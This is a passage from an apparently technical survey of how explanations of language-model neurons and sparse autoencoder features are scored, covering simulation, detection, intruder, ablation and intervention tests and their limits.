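Bolukbasi and colleagues described this danger before automated scoring existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they found that a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same was true of combinations of neurons. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to common text collections, which contain only a narrow range of the possible English sentences.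 *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

Testing an explanation on the corpus it was written from can't expose this illusion, because new passages from that corpus have the same gaps. A mixed corpus helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that consistent behaviour is more meaningful on the Pile because its passages come from several sources, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one of them.

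The corpus also determines which features get a score. In van der Ben and colleagues' sample, 258 Pythia features activated at least once on the Pile, but only 143 had the full ten activating passages. On Wikipedia, the counts were 215 and 131. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of Gemma features never fired on their web text, compared with 1 percent on a version of the Pile. Among the features they could score, the corpus made little difference to the median detection score (0.74 against 0.76).

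### Measuring interpretability without an explanation

A low score can mean that a feature has no clear pattern, that the explainer failed to describe the pattern, or that the scorer failed to apply the description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose remove the explanation, which leaves only the feature and the judge as possible causes of a low score.

Their main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Markers surround the active tokens in those four and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, and random guessing is right 20 percent of the time.

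Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They picked the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. People could therefore see a pattern in most of the features without a written explanation.

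Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. That is higher than any correlation with human ratings in the earlier study, although here the model and the people did the same task. Claude generally scored lower than the people, so it wasn't relying on patterns that they couldn't see. The choice of judge still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B got only 27 percent right.

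The two human judges agreed at 0.87 on 40 features. Each feature had three to five questions, so chance alone would make each judge's scores vary widely. Agreement was probably this high because both judges answered the same questions.

Intruder detection doesn't use an explanation, so comparing it with the explanation-based scores can help show whether a low score comes from the explanation or the feature. Across the 56 features, human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. If a feature has high intruder accuracy but a low detection score, it has a visible pattern that the explanation doesn't convey, so a better explainer might help. If both are low, rewriting the explanation probably won't help.

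Intruder detection can also test whether a feature means the same thing at different activation strengths. Paulo and Belrose showed Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one decile of activation strength and one from another. If features were simple on-off detectors of one concept, the odd passage would be impossible to find. When four passages came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama found the odd one 51 percent of the time. In the reverse arrangement, it did so only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The result rules out most of these features being both binary and monosemantic. It doesn't fit a smooth scale of intensity either, since Llama should then find the odd passage about equally often in both arrangements.

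A faster version replaces the language model judge with a small encoder. It computes a vector for each passage and checks whether activating passages lie closer to one another than to non-activating ones. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder accuracy, probably because the encoder represents the passage as a whole and gives little weight to the marked tokens.

Intruder detection still has the problem of easy negatives, even though it uses no explanation. The intruder is a passage for another feature, so it will seldom resemble the four activating ones, and its random marks may look out of place whatever the feature responds to. An unrelated intruder would be easy to spot whether the feature fires on every "stop" or only on "stop" after "don't". Features that respond to single words in a randomly initialised network should also score well. Intruder detection therefore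 measures whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, not how precisely that pattern can be stated.

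## Whether explanations predict the effects of interventions

An explanation can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without showing what the neuron does, as in OpenAI's example of the full-stop neuron. OpenAI also acknowledged that its method describes when a neuron fires but not the mechanism that makes it fire, so even a high-scoring explanation captures only a correlation and could do very badly on text unlike the test passages.

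An explanation can score well without identifying what makes a neuron fire. For example, one hypothetical neuron might respond to the character "." and another to the end of a sentence. In ordinary prose they would fire in nearly the same places, so the explanation "full stops" would score well for both. On "Dr. Smith" or "version 2.0", only the first would fire.

### Ablation scoring

Ablation scoring, the more expensive test for which Bills and colleagues mostly substituted the correlation, replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the subject model's next-token probabilities change. Atkinson and Feucht give a formula that amounts to

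ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average difference between the model's normal output and its output when the predicted activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(mean) is the same difference when the neuron's average activation replaces them instead. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

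Suppose that replacing a neuron's activations with their average changes the output by 0.004, and replacing them with the simulator's predictions changes it by 0.003. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.003/0.004, or 0.25. Perfect predictions score 1, and the score is negative if the predictions change the output more than the average does.

This test weights each prediction error by its effect on the output, which the correlation can't do. If the output depended on the timetable unit's activation on Toronto but hardly at all on its activation on Ottawa, an explanation that left out Ottawa would score almost as well as one that included it.

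Like the correlation, ablation scoring still tests only a claim about which inputs activate the neuron. A simulator that predicted the full-stop neuron's activations exactly would score 1 whether the model used the neuron to capitalize the next word or to count sentences.

### The best-scoring explanations on new sentences

Huang and colleagues tested explanations that OpenAI's method had rated highest. About 1,700 neurons, roughly the top 0.6 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. The researchers sampled 300 of them and built two sets of sentences for each.

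- **Precision.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should activate on all of them.
- **Recall.** The researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fits the explanation.

A manual check found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it receives tokens instead of letters. A simple program therefore judged the spelling cases.

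Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations do contain information about their neurons. But on average, more than a third of the words that an explanation covers did not activate its neuron, and the explanation missed half of the text that did.

Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, which gives no evidence that an explanation scoring 0.95 is more reliable than one scoring 0.8. But all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range hides most correlations, so this doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless.

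The errors show what the explanations missed. The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it misses are ones without "on" before them, so its activation seems to depend on the preposition as well as the day. Another neuron was explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but its activations had about the same distribution when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, changing "a negligible impact" to "a drastic impact", for example. At least six of the 100 faulty explanations they inspected by hand had failed on opposites. Most of the recall errors came from text that had no clear link to the explanation but had a coherent theme of its own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

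The test counts any activation above zero as active, which probably lowers recall by including weak activations that the explainer never saw. Vague wording also makes the explanations hard to score. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues dropped ambiguous sentences from the test, which if anything favors the explanations.

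### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses a neuron for the concept named in the neuron's explanation. For example, a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation, then rerun the first prompt with that activation in place of the neuron's own. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score for this procedure, called an interchange intervention, is the share of prompt pairs that give the swapped answer.

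The researchers chose six concepts that cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27 percent of the total, and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of explanations | One of its two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | convert 2 miles to 3.2 kilometres |
| Verbs | 9% | put "play" into the past tense |
| Locations | 4% | name the capital of Canada |
| Names of people | 1% | refer to Alice as "she" |
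| Time expressions | 0.3% | name the day after Wednesday |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | continue "the trees, which" with "were" |

Each task used at least 30 different words or phrases that GPT-2 XL handled correctly, paired at random to make 256 tests. In the first 24 layers, the researchers swapped activations on the word that expresses the concept, and in later layers on the last token of the prompt.

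Because a single neuron seldom carries a whole concept, they swapped groups of neurons. They ranked neurons by the score of their explanation for the concept and took the top K percent, with K between 1 and 100. For comparison, they also swapped random groups and groups chosen without explanations, by taking the neurons that were most active on the concept's words and least active on the other tokens in the test prompts.

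On every task except numbers, groups of neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as random groups did. Even on numbers, they did far worse than groups chosen by activation. Huang and colleagues concluded that using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit would work about as well as picking neurons at random.

Swapping all the neurons together affected every task, most strongly in the first layer, where the 20 percent of neurons with the most specific activations accounted for 80 percent of the effect. That 20 percent is still about 1,300 neurons. In the middle and later layers, swapping neurons had an effect only when the swaps covered several consecutive layers at once.

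An explanation such as "years" can be exactly right for a neuron that still fails the swap test. Both prompts in a pair contain a year, so a neuron that fired equally on every year would have the same activation in both, and the swap would change nothing. To pass, a neuron has to carry information about which year appears. This may account for some of the poor results, but not all of them, because the groups chosen by activation did much better on the same test. Those groups had some advantage, though, because the researchers used the test prompts to choose them.

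### Intervention scoring

OpenAI's method gives the explainer no information about a neuron's effects, so the explainer's failure to describe them is unsurprising. Paulo and colleagues instead had a model write explanations from the effects and then scored those explanations. They intended this approach for features like "reputation", whose ordinary explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

For each feature, the researchers sampled 40 passages in which it activates, from across the activation range, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. They gave the explainer ten of these passages, along with the next tokens whose probability rose most when they strengthened the feature. The explainer then summarised what the feature promotes. In one example in its prompt, "one", "10" and "4" became more likely, and the summary is "numbers".

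The other 30 passages were for scoring. The subject model continued each passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The scorer, a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, then read each continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers recorded the probability that it gave to the explanation as the next words. The score is

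S = average over passages of [log p(explanation | text with the intervention) − log p(explanation | text without it)]

Suppose the explanation "reputation" has a log probability of −9 after the normal text and −6 after the text with the feature strengthened. The difference of 3 means that the intervention made the explanation about 20 times more likely. An explanation unrelated to the effect would have a difference of about zero.

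The intervention must be equally strong for every feature, because a strong enough intervention makes any feature easy to describe. If it made the model produce the word "reputation" after every passage, a scorer could easily identify the effect, but the result would show little about what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. If the model gives two words equal probability, an intervention that changes the probabilities to 90 and 10 percent has a KL divergence of 0.51, and one that changes them to 99 and 1 percent has a divergence of 1.61. The researchers adjusted the intervention for each feature until the average divergence was within about 10 percent of a target, and compared features only at the same target.

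Features of the trained SAE scored higher than those of an SAE with random directions, and correct explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. The random SAE is a fairly easy control to beat, since its median fuzzing score is also low, at 0.55.

The slightly negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, mentioned earlier, comes from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and did not hold at every layer. Early layers, which are furthest from the output, had low intervention scores throughout, so there was little to correlate. Layer 41 also showed little correlation, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Each feature in this comparison has two explanations, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its effects and scored by intervention. The correlation therefore does not test whether an explanation of a feature's inputs predicts its effects.

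### Descriptions written from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests each description on the inputs that activate the feature and on the effects of strengthening it. In the input test, a model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model writes text with the feature strengthened, then with each of two random features strengthened, at matched KL divergences. A judge model reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

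They compared the usual descriptions, written from activating passages, with two kinds written from outputs:

- **Vocabulary projection** applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, directly to the feature's direction. The explainer summarises the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text.
- **Token change** strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

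For features from Gemma 2 2B's main activation vectors, the judge picked the right set of texts 49.2 percent of the time using descriptions written from activating passages, compared with 56.5 percent using vocabulary projection and 54.9 percent using token change. So descriptions of inputs predict effects better than guessing, but less well than descriptions of outputs.

The order reversed on the input test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from activating passages passed 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for vocabulary projection and 74 percent for token change. The descriptions that Choi and colleagues had chosen from many candidates by simulation score did best, at 89.8 percent, but they too did worse than the output methods on the output test. Choosing by simulation score therefore gives a better description of when a neuron fires, but it does not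 fix the description of the neuron's effects.

Giving the explainer evidence about both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output worked best overall. For example, one feature activates on text about business and competition, and strengthening it makes the model write about war. Either observation alone is misleading, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

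Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 percent the output description was a broader version of the input one, and for 13 percent they had no clear relation. The researchers looked only at descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement among all features is probably lower.

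They also used output descriptions to look for text that activates "dead" features, which had never fired on the collected text. Out of a sample of 1,850, they found activating prompts for 491 features of Gemma's main activation vectors and for 85 features of its MLP layers. In 73 percent of these cases, the prompt was the marker that opens a text, followed by a single token. Such prompts are hardly normal input, so although these features can fire, it is less clear that they do anything when the model reads ordinary text.

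Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy. Vocabulary projection is weak in early layers, and both output methods can describe only effects that can be expressed as single tokens, so they would work poorly for a feature that tracked position in a sentence. They should clearly show the effect of a full-stop neuron that prompted capital letters, but might miss that of one that counted sentences.

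*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process images. The method adds a feature's direction to the model's internal representation of a blank white image, then prompts the same model to explain what it sees. This takes a single pass through the model and does not require collecting images that activate the feature.

### Features whose removal does the most damage

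Average scores would make explanations look better than they are if explanations were worst for the features a model relies on most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* seems at first to show that they are. For eight models, it compares the detection scores of the 100 features whose removal most increases the model's prediction error with those of 100 random features. The table shows the average AUROC for five of the models, with random negatives.

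| Subject model | 100 random features | 100 most damaging | 100 most damaging, corrected SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.521 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.742 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.768 |

Explanations of GPT-2's most damaging features score no better than chance. Roughly the same is true for Qwen, and explanations for two smaller Pythia models not in the table score 0.566 and 0.551. In Llama, explanations of the most damaging features score as high as those of random features, and in Gemma the gap is small. When the explainer and scorer swap roles, the gap for GPT-2 shrinks, with scores of 0.665 for the most damaging features and 0.714 for random ones.

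The low scores seem to come largely from how the SAEs reconstruct activations. A few tokens in these models have extremely large activations, and in the middle layers 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and does a lot of damage, although the feature may not represent anything. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data.

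The correction removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, the most damaging features then score almost as well as random ones. The correction lowers the score in Llama, so it isn't a general improvement.

In a further test, the researchers chose five of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage and changed their activations to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, it worked 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent of the time, respectively. Damage from removal is therefore not a reliable sign of a feature's role, and a low correlation between damage and explanation scores may reflect problems with the damage measure more than with the explanations.

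### What interventions can get wrong

Removing a feature can also make it look less important than it is. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas in chat models, gives two reasons for avoiding removal. An SAE may split one concept over several features, so the others still represent it when one is removed. The model may also recompute the same information at a later token. A researcher who removed a correctly labelled feature could therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the label was false.

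Strengthening a feature has the opposite weakness, because it can push the activation to levels that never occur in normal text, where the model's behaviour may have little to do with its behaviour elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that removal suggests a feature is necessary on a certain kind of text, while strengthening suggests it is sufficient in a certain context. It does not count a label as evidence by itself, and it recommends testing effects across many prompts, with controls.

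*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tries to avoid unnatural activations by using only values that a feature takes on real inputs. It sets the feature to its value on another input, removes it, and restores it, then compares the model's behaviour with its behaviour on the matching natural input. It also cites an audit by Galeone and colleagues (2026), in which the direction that detects made-up entities could differ from the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. An explanation such as "made-up names" could then correctly describe when a feature fires but mislead anyone who strengthened the feature to produce refusals.

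The inputs a feature responds to do sometimes predict its effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edits road images by turning a green light red or by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and records how much each SAE feature in a driving model responds. It then strengthens the same features by hand. Features that respond to the edits also tend to increase braking when strengthened. The study plots only the features that responded most to each edit, and a driving model has far fewer possible responses to a red light than a language model has to a full stop. Still, the result shows that a description of inputs can be a good guide to effects when an input has one obvious response.

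Strengthening a feature can also change other behaviour. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict, before any intervention, how consistent a feature's effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread to unrelated outputs. None of the explanation scores measures either property.

### Whether the explanations or the neurons are at fault

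One defence of simulation and detection scoring is that a description of inputs isn't meant to describe a causal role. This is fair, and Huang and colleagues define the two claims separately. Someone who wants to know when a concept is present needs a description of inputs that also holds on unusual text, and the neuron explanations' precision of 0.64 already counts against them for that use. A high simulation score is weak evidence for editing or steering the model, because that requires knowing what effect the intervention will have.

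A second defence is that single neurons may be the wrong unit, in which case no explanation of one neuron could predict much. Huang and colleagues largely agree. They found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer. They also trained simple classifiers to recognise a concept from one or more neurons. With one neuron, the F1 score was 0.60 for neurons with a matching explanation and 0.29 for random ones. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so 16 random neurons carried nearly as much information about the concept as 16 with a matching explanation.

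The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports one exception, in which changing a single neuron raised the probability of the answer "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4 percent. That is a large effect for one neuron, though probably not enough to change the model's answer.

Using neurons as the unit doesn't fully account for the explanations' poor results, because Huang and colleagues' activation-based method picked groups of the same neurons that carried much of the effect. Groups picked using GPT-4's explanations mostly did no better than chance. Running the same ranking test on SAE features would help to show whether the unit or the explanations caused the poor results. If groups of features chosen by their explanations still did no better than random groups, the explanations would be the more likely problem.
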